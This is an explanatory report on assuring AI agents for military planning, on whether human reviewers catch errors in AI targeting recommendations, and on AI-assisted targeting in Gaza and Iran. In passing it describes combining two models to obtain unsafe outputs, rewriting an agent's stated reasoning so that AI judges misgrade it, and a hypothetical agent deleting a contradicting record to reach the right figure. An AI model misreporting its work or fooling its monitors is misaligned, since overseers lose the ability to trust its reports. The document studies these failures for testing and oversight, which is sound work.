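In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent tracks units across a theatre of war and proposes new tasks for them. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes reassigning the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both in the class "reassign a unit", and might sample only the harmless one. Adding a class for screening units would fix this case, but the agent can combine units, tasks and times in ways that nobody has listed.

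In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea and air around a naval task group and decides which radars, aircraft and submarines to query. If testers jam one radar to measure the effect, the agent may turn to other sources. The jamming would then change which inputs the agent uses as well as the quality of the radar's data. The designed experiments that work well for drones depend on separating these effects.

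The naval agent also carries its tactical picture from one watch to the next, storing inferences alongside observations without marking which is which. An officer coming on duty might see "fishing vessel" and not know whether a patrol aircraft saw nets or the agent inferred it from the vessel's speed. The sailors who took over the watch on USS Gettysburg had a similar problem when nobody told them their IFF was faulty.

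Testing an agent's objective is harder still. If an agent recommends moving a unit to a new task, it may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted, and the recommendation can look the same either way.

Teams of agents can fail in ways that single agents do not. For example, three agents may produce sound plans for supply, strike and reconnaissance, but each for a different timetable. Richard and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3 per cent using either model alone. The result shows that models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. However, the attacker chose the combination to cause harm, so the 43 per cent figure does not estimate how often a military system would fail.

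### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues judge that no publicly documented method supports a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". They think testers could still support narrower claims, though many of the methods are at an early stage of research.

An army could limit the depot agent's mission, for example by approving it only to report fuel stocks for one brigade from eight listed sources. Developers of automated cars similarly declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then test a sample of situations from that range. But a military agent also faces an enemy who will look for ways to push it outside its declared conditions.

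The declaration may also need to be very detailed. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, a study from May 2026, had four language models play games in which they could go to war. In the basic version, Sonnet was strongly cooperative, while GPT-5 and Gemini were highly prone to conflict. When the game had a finite number of periods, the war rate was 100 per cent for all four models. Someone who had approved Sonnet for its restraint in the basic game could not have predicted its behaviour in the finite one from that result.

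Testers can also check the whole sequence of actions instead of only the final answer. The depot agent might give the right fuel figure after deleting a record that contradicted it. Long sequences leave more room for mistakes. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, an agent will complete a 50-step task without error only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). An agent can correct some of its mistakes if it notices them, but an early mistake can also cause errors in every later step.

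People can't read thousands of these sequences, so researchers often have another language model grade them. Richard and colleagues report that in the first such benchmark with expert annotations, no AI judge did well on every type of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who could influence what the agent writes could exploit this. The paper therefore recommends AI judges for exploring and sorting cases, but not for certifying a system.

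Software can enforce some limits while the agent runs. For example, it could block any reassignment of a screening unit until a named officer approves it. Testers can check a rule like that much more thoroughly than they can check an agent's judgement, if someone can translate the commander's intention into a condition a program can test. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits written by the deploying organisation alone may determine what an agent can reach but not under whose authority it acts. That would matter in a coalition whose members have different rules of engagement.

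### Variation between runs

The remaining claim is that an agent's behaviour varies only within a measured range. Testers give the agent the same task many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record how much the results differ. An average success rate isn't enough to show this variation. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), which studied a company's document-search system, found a substantial gap between the share of questions the system answered correctly on at least one run and the share it answered correctly on every run.

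Two planning agents that each succeed in 80 per cent of runs can differ in how consistent they are. One might always solve eight kinds of problem out of ten and always fail at the other two, while the other has an 80 per cent chance of solving any problem. If each agent attempts every problem five times, the first solves the same 80 per cent of problems each time. The second solves almost every problem at least once, but solves only 33 per cent of them (0.8⁵) all five times. A commander can avoid the first agent's failures by not using it for those two kinds of problem, but can't do the same with the second, which could fail at any problem.

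Early differences between runs can grow with each step, but measurements suggest that some agents are steadier than this would imply. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents reliably picked the same tools in the same order and varied mainly in the details they passed to those tools. Changes in the choice or order of tools predicted failure, but changes in the details made no significant difference. That finding may not apply to a request for artillery fire, because the details include the grid reference.

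### When evidence expires

Under the usual approach, test results remain valid until someone declares a change to the system. An agent with a memory can change without anyone declaring it, so Richard and colleagues want test results to expire under set conditions and any remaining uncertainty to have a named owner. For the depot agent, approval might lapse after 90 days, when the agent gains a new source, or when its behaviour leaves the measured range. An officer would then have to renew the approval or withdraw it.

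Testers could detect such a change by keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and giving it and the current version the same sample of live inputs. If the two disagree more than repeated runs of the frozen copy do, something has changed since approval. The comparison needs a fixed reference because comparing each month only with the previous one can miss gradual change. If an agent's behaviour shifts by two percentage points a month, an alarm set to sound at a monthly shift of five points will never sound, even though the total shift after a year could be 24 points.

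A disagreement between the tested and fielded versions doesn't show which is wrong, since the fielded agent may have learned something true about the depots. Wiping its memory would restore the tested version but lose anything true it had learned. Deleting only the mistaken note about flooding may not be enough, because the agent may already have copied it into a summary or passed it to another agent.

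Staged fielding uses the same idea from the start. The depot agent could first answer questions alongside staff who ignore its answers. It could then advise one battalion that checks all its advice, and later the whole brigade, with spot checks. Each stage produces evidence from real conditions and ends with a new decision on fielding. The general in charge of the Army's network agents similarly said he would loosen their limits step by step.

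Success at one stage is evidence for the next only to the extent that conditions stay the same. A battalion that checks every answer will catch a stale supply feed that a brigade making spot checks might miss. An expiry date on the agent's approval is credible only if the brigade can still work without the agent. If approval lapses in the middle of a campaign and the staff no longer know how to track fuel themselves, the officer responsible will be under great pressure to renew it.

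Programmes would also need a quick procedure for harmless changes. Richard and colleagues point to American medical device rules, which let a manufacturer agree a limited set of later modifications with the regulator in advance. Nobody has yet determined how large a change in an agent's behaviour should trigger a new test.

### How well AI plans today

Several groups have measured how well AI performs planning tasks, though most tested a language model answering a single prompt, without the tools and memory of a full agent. The most detailed public test covers mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out its tasks, limits and unknowns before anyone proposes a plan. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the vendor Scale AI, gave 20 models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory.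 Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the models' briefs.

The best model got 62 per cent of the points right. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58 per cent for points stated in a single document, 49 per cent for points that required combining several, and 33 per cent for points that a planner had to infer. About six in ten of the missed points were omissions. One packet named seven partner governments, but a brief reduced them to "willing regional partners" without stating anything false that an officer reading it could correct.

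Setting the models to reason for longer changed their scores only slightly, sometimes for the worse. One model's content filter also cut off every brief on one crisis, and four of the five on another, in mid-sentence. A headquarters would want to find this kind of failure in testing, before it relied on the model in a war.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human briefs for comparison, because writing one takes a planning team a week or more, so we can't tell from the 62 per cent whether the models are better or worse than a human staff. An AI judge graded the briefs. Overall, it agreed with four experienced planners about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately. Its count of three to five serious wrong moves per brief is less reliable. In a sample of 22 verdicts on critical mistakes, most of the planners found the mistake in two cases and the judge found it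 in ten. The form may have confused the graders, since a "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present.

In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, by contrast, the best program's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time, about twice the human rate. DASH 3 tested whether plans were workable, and a planner can produce a workable plan while missing much of what MA-Bench requires. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explains that the winning company had helped its software by converting the briefing documents and spreadsheets into a form it could process. The organisers had also deliberately given the human planners unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that proposing courses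 of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

A program can score highly without being tested for a known fault, such as choosing the wrong weapon for the weather. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an earlier experiment in which AI produced a plan in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a person, but some plans used infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. According to the U.S. Air Force, the DASH 3 simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The 97 per cent score is therefore weak evidence that programs have stopped making this mistake. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports a later test in the series, of joint battle management by the Air Force and Space Force, which is closer to testing the assembled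 system.

The version of a model that forces field also matters. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945, with the names removed. The strongest proprietary models mostly complied with the law of war, but small models meant for devices in the field violated it in nearly 70 per cent of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers withheld information or compressed a model to fit limited hardware. If an army tests a full model in a data centre but installs a compressed one in a vehicle, the argument in its assurance case no longer holds, even before the agent learns anything new.

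### How far the criticism reaches

Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses of existing tests from written descriptions. They did not give an agent to a test organisation and record what the testers missed, so the 240 practices show how widely they read, not how often tests fail. Classified programmes may have solved some of the problems, and experienced testers do useful things that aren't in any manual. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts, which may have favoured people who shared their concerns.

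Human staffs would also fail to meet several of the eight assumptions. Two headquarters given the same problem will write different plans, and officers learn, consult new sources and change priorities without any formal change of version. Armies still certify headquarters through exercises, so an agent's failure to meet the assumptions isn't enough to rule it out. But armies have long experience of how officers go wrong, and different officers usually make different mistakes, whereas many agents built on one model can make the same mistake at once. These differences favour starting an agent in a narrow role, like a new lieutenant, and widening that role as evidence accumulates.

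The paper does not assess supervisability, although the Agent Network announcement's promise to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision" depends on it. Testers would need experiments with people to find out whether officers can really overrule an agent or whether their approval has become a formality, and the documents that Richard and colleagues reviewed did not cover such experiments. Testers would also need a stable measure of the agent's reliability, because whether officers trust it too much or too little depends on how often it is right. If the agent's error rate doubles after testers measure officers' trust, they will have to measure again.

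## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Agent Network leaves every targeting decision to a person, so much of its safety depends on whether that person can recognise and refuse a bad recommendation. Results from experiments on similar tasks vary widely. West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an AI about one time in twelve. The share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent when an AI's suggestion was wrong. The conditions in which people reviewed the advice probably explain much of the difference.

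### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an officer has to approve a strike on a building that software has labelled a weapons store. To catch a wrong label, the officer needs time, information that doesn't come from the software, and the skill to interpret it. To stop the strike, the officer also needs the authority to refuse and no reason to fear punishment for refusing.

A reviewer who is short of time can only judge whether a recommendation looks plausible. If Maven reached the pace Army leaders hoped for, one person would have 72 seconds for each decision. In that time, a reviewer could see that a building is a warehouse, but could not ask the last patrol that passed it what was inside. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that people under time pressure struggle to verify such recommendations independently. Critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September 2026, according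 to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

More time doesn't help reviewers if all their information comes from one mistaken source. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The report was false, and an analyst had used AI to prepare it, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Military planes were already in the air when somebody found the mistake, Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*. The officers planning the operation could have checked every detail of the plan and still missed the error, because it was in the report they started from. The story rests on four anonymous sources (The Straits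 Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026), and it doesn't make clear how the analyst used the AI.

Reviewers also often lack the skill to catch the machine's errors. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, writes for the Modern War Institute that armies rarely pair an AI agent with someone expert enough to audit its output. He expects inexperienced leaders to defer to the agent more than experienced ones.

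An officer who spots the error still has to act on it. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and staff evaluations determine whether staff treat judgement as a duty or as friction. If a headquarters rates its staff on targets processed per hour, every refusal lowers someone's score, even if the rules allow anyone to refuse. The Navy found a related weakness on USS Gettysburg, where subordinates did not press their objections. War on the Rocks and IAPS also both note that a reviewer can't approve an option the software has already discarded.

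Even a well-placed reviewer may stop paying attention if errors are rare. At 15 minutes per target, an officer reviews 32 targets in an eight-hour shift. If 3 per cent are wrong, the officer sees about one mistake per shift. At an error rate of 0.3 per cent, that falls to about one every ten shifts. The better software is safer overall, but its reviewer spends weeks approving correct recommendations and gets little practice at finding wrong ones.

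False alarms can wear down attention in a similar way. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine introduced in 1982. Operators had to press a key to continue after an error message. Messages were so common, and so rarely meaningful, that operators restarted the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. The machine's software faults led to six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. In one accident, the operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses.

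Tiredness affects judgement as well as attention. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who used automatic cues to search for undersea threats. Their detection rate did not fall as they tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms. The cues did not improve detection when people were alert.

### Reviewing a thousand targets

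Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 30 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the mistakes stops 18 and passes 12. A second reviewer who is equally good and works independently would pass about five of those 12.

The second review catches far fewer errors if both reviewers rely on the same source. If the first reviewer missed the 12 errors because an outdated record lists those buildings as military sites, a second reviewer who consults the same record will approve nearly all of them too.

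| Arrangement | Wrong targets approved | Reviewers' time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 30 | None |
| One reviewer | 12 | 250 hours |
| Two independent reviewers | About 5 | Just under 500 hours |
| Two reviewers using the same outdated record | Near 12 | Just under 500 hours |

The second review takes about 245 hours, since it covers only the targets that the first reviewer approved. It prevents either seven wrongful strikes or almost none, depending on where the second reviewer gets information. A recent image of each building might therefore help more than another reviewer's approval.

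Reviewers also reject some correct targets. If each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, one reviewer rejects about 49 of the 970 correct targets and two together reject about 95. Allowing only 72 seconds per target would cut the first review to 20 hours, but reviewers would then probably catch fewer than 60 per cent of the mistakes.

### Nine thousand civilians identify aircraft

The 60 per cent figure is invented, and the real one depends partly on how readily people follow a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on this in a military setting, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

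Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on features such as the shape of its tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and the advice was right or wrong at random. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth the participant got no advice.

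In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who got advice changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Most of the factors tested had small effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5. Skill at the task had a larger effect. After AI advice, participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, while those with a perfect score switched 18 per cent of the time.

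Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle, and dropped to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The estimate for people with the most background is uncertain because there were so few of them, and only 25 participants answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly.

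The main measure also counts a switch to the right answer and a switch to the wrong one alike, so it does not show how often people made mistakes. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a British study with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, measured accuracy directly. It asked 295 members of the public whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, and half the guidance they received was wrong. They were right about 76 per cent of the time with correct guidance and 57 per cent with wrong guidance. Their overall score was 66 per cent, almost the same as the 67 per cent that people in an earlier study scored without guidance. Whether the guidance supposedly came from an AI or from people made no significant difference.

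Neither experiment can show how well a trained analyst would do. Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from civilians. But the civilians got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and it makes sense for someone who is guessing to take advice. They also made only ten decisions, and no lives depended on them.

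### What soldiers and cadets did

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates estimated with the statistical model were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

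The cadets knew more about AI, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that their education helped. They were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent during practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, but the two groups also took the survey three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. This figure may be misleading, because the cadets' rate seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change. The rate is a share of 516 trials, which is nearly every easier round in which the cadets got AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent = 519). If so, the cadets rejected correct advice much less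 often than reported.

Stronger evidence of distrust comes from Israel, where Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system. They ran two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says they found no evidence of automation bias, but he asks readers to treat a single study with caution.

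The Israeli result shows that soldiers do not automatically defer to software, but it does not show that they catch its errors. Someone who approves fewer strikes may be rejecting valid and invalid targets alike. Participants in an experiment may also take more care than reviewers in a war, and press reports describe some reviews in Gaza as lasting about 20 seconds.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in Australia in control of a simulated remote gun (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee watched 12 video clips of a stranger near friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions, though a sample of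 81 could have missed a moderate effect.

In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, they imply that trainees made the right choice in about 93 per cent of the sharper clips with a rifle, but in only 29 per cent of those with a camera, shooting someone who posed no threat in the rest. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes if the trainees had paid attention to it.

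### Why a reliable machine is harder to check

The cadets in these experiments had good reason to doubt the machine. Half the advice in the West Point task was wrong, and the Australian researchers had told their trainees that labels could be inaccurate. Users of a targeting system that is right 97 per cent of the time have much less reason to doubt it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

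Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found the same pattern more widely. People made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The cadets' 8 per cent is therefore probably too optimistic for a system with a good record. The radiologists' results may be too pessimistic for an analyst who can check a target against another source.

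### Remedies

Displays that show how certain the software is can help reviewers decide where to spend their time. In the West Point experiment, cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made little difference to comparable civilians. But a misleading score can do harm. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people acting as forensic examiners compared a suspect with three faces that had randomly assigned confidence scores. The researchers predicted that participants would think the face with the highest score looked most like the suspect, and found that bias affected both what participants saw and what they decided. Testers would therefore have to check the scores as carefully as the labels.

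Explanations have had mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the difference between trust in the system and trust in human officers. This helps if soldiers are rejecting good recommendations, but would do harm if it also led them to approve bad ones. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs led users to question the output and verify it themselves.

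A simpler measure is to warn people that the AI can make mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with the help of an AI that consistently misclassified one kind, and then classified more without it. Earlier work had found that people keep repeating an AI's mistake after they stop using it, and the warning reduced this effect. The Australian trainees were also warned, but they appear to have ignored the software's correct labels along with the wrong ones. Telling them which objects the software tended to confuse might have worked better.

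Another approach is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Every participant in the aircraft experiments did this, which may be one reason the cadets resisted wrong advice so well, but with no comparison group, the experiments can't show how much difference it made. Answering first also takes longer, and it could make people cling to their own mistakes.

Commanders could also plant known errors among the real recommendations, as airport security software adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planting 50 errors among the 1,000 targets would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 3 to nearly 8 per cent and add 12.5 hours of review. If a reviewer caught 30 of the 50, their catch rate would probably be between 45 and 75 per cent. Lyell and Coiera's finding is indirect evidence that more frequent errors would also keep reviewers alert.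 Planted errors reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to test, and software would have to remove every planted error before it could reach a weapon.

None of these experiments tested a second reviewer. The example of the 1,000 targets assumes each reviewer works as hard as they would alone, but someone who knows a colleague will check the same target may look less closely.

### Should a person approve every action?

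Requiring approval for each action is a small burden when there are hours to decide, but a serious one when a Patriot crew has seconds to stop a missile. Lauren Kahn, a co-author of both aircraft experiments, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) that putting a person in the loop creates a false sense of security and can add to the mental load on someone already under stress. She gives the example of carrier launches, when F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer is less likely to make a mistake.

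People also make many errors, as the Australian trainees did with the camera. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgement but opens with his Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, when few soldiers would be reliable reviewers.

Supporters of human approval reply that it also establishes who is responsible. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take precautions to verify that their targets are military objectives, a duty that *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* examines. If an officer must approve each target, a named person has that duty and can answer for it. Hawkins makes a similar point about the Army, where keeping a human in the loop means the decision is the commander's own.

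Kahn argues that people can be responsible without controlling each action. A pilot remains responsible during a hands-off launch, and navies hold officers to account when ships run aground. In missile defence, responsibility could lie with the commander who switches on automatic fire and sets its area and duration. That seems fairer than blaming an operator who had four seconds to object. Approval can obscure responsibility if the reviewer had no real chance of finding the error, because the people who set the pace and supplied the bad record can then cite that approval in their own defence.

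Planned strikes on buildings usually allow more time, and the case for individual approval is stronger. Individual approval also lets an officer refuse a lawful strike that isn't worth the deaths it would cause. Shereshevsky worries about losing this restraint. The law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and forces have often held back partly because they could find only a limited number of targets. In his illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 in a day. Reviewing 50 targets at 15 minutes each takes 12.5 hours, which two officers could manage in a day. Approval would therefore do little to limit the number of strikes unless the officers could also refuse lawful ones.

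## What has AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran shown?

Israel's war in Gaza and the American air campaign against Iran are the largest known cases of armed forces using software to produce targets faster than officers could find them by hand. People approved the targets in both cases. Most of what the public knows about those approvals comes from anonymous insiders, journalists and outside investigators, because neither military has released its internal records.

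### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender picks out people. Both became widely known through the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote about them for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two outlets critical of Israel's conduct in Gaza. His report on Gospel appeared in November 2023 and the one on Lavender in April 2024. The Lavender report relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting.

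Israeli commanders had said openly that AI helped them find targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said before the war that intelligence officers used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a new system had produced 100 in a day during the 2021 fighting.

According to Abraham's sources, officers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned what those people had in common, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. It then gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people above a threshold became suspected fighters. At its height, the list of suspects held about 37,000 names. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him.

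About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers act on the list without re-examining the intelligence behind each name. The sources said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly checking that the target was a man. In the first weeks of the war, they said, officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior fighter, and several times accepted more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander.

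The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a statement The Guardian published in April 2024, it said it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently, and that it does not strike when it expects excessive harm to civilians.

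A database that cross-references intelligence could also score people, so the dispute is largely about whether analysts really made those independent examinations. No outsider has inspected the software or the approval records. The claim about accepted civilian deaths has the best support. In December 2024 The New York Times reported, from its own interviews with soldiers and officials, that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack that day.

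The 90 per cent figure is harder to interpret because it depends on whom the checkers counted as a fighter. One source told Abraham that the training data had included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Officers also changed the threshold for listing people during the war, and a test of an early list can't show how accurate a longer one was. The sample size was probably not the main problem, since 300 names would put the true share between about 86 and 93 per cent.

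### Wrong names and permitted deaths

If one name in ten was wrong across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not fighters. The reported review, which checked that the target was male, would have found few of them, because the people Lavender marked by mistake reportedly included policemen and men who shared a name with a fighter.

Civilians wrongly listed as targets may account for only a small part of the civilian deaths. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes on listed men, 100 of whom are civilians listed by mistake, and each strike also kills five bystanders, for a total of 5,100 civilian deaths. With a perfect list, it would carry out only 900 strikes, but those would still kill 4,500 bystanders. If it kept the faulty list but held bystander deaths to one per strike, it would kill 1,100 civilians. These numbers are invented, and the reported limits of 15 or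 20 bystander deaths per strike were ceilings rather than averages. But the example shows why a more accurate classifier can't make up for a permissive limit.

Officers also chose the threshold, the length of the review and the practice of attacking men at home. A force working from paper files could make the same choices, but it would struggle to apply them to 37,000 people. Reviewing the whole list takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds a name and 9,250 hours at 15 minutes a name, so a real review would have required far more analysts or a much shorter list. The law professor Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that AI multiplies old human errors such as confirmation bias. If the six officers are right, AI also multiplied the effects of policy choices in Gaza.

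### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The pace then fell. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

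Maven handles moving and fixed targets differently. It picks out moving targets, such as a missile launcher on the road, from live video. For a fixed target such as a naval base, intelligence staff have usually kept a file for years. Maven combines these files with new data on one map, and it can give a site's coordinates and rank it against others.

Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over limits on the model's use. Analysts can question the system in ordinary language. Klare describes commanders asking for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

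Accounts differ on how far Claude chose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Both accounts may describe the same process, since a point of interest becomes a target when an officer approves it.

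CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its figures for speed and staffing only measure output. At least one of the 13,000 targets was apparently based on wrong information, and nobody has published the total number that were.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was in a building that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By early 2016 the Iranians had walled off the school and given it separate entrances, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

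The American record of the site did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of potential targets, in which each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. The Post's source thought the Minab entry was the responsibility of either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the US command for the Middle East. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

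In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who develop targets. Others reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

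Shanahan, the retired general who also led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career while the military spent two decades on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

As war approached, planners added hundreds of locations to lists that went back decades. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers normally check fixed targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who has seen only the old images has little reason to find anything odd. Target vetting, an optional further step, tests the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether Central Command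 used it here.

Software that Central Command used to develop targets carried alerts that intelligence on sites in Iran was years out of date and needed checking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a CNN investigation. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war.

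A person then approved the target, normally a three-star commander after a legal review. The name of the officer who approved this one is not public. If the lawyers and the commander relied on the same entry as everyone before them, an old Revolutionary Guard naval facility would have looked like a lawful target to them too.

### The strike and its dead

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. News of the bombing of Tehran reached the school at about 9.40 a.m., and staff began phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children. The time of the strike on the school is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10.45, but one father told the Washington Post that he arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. Video shows what experts identified as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel has.

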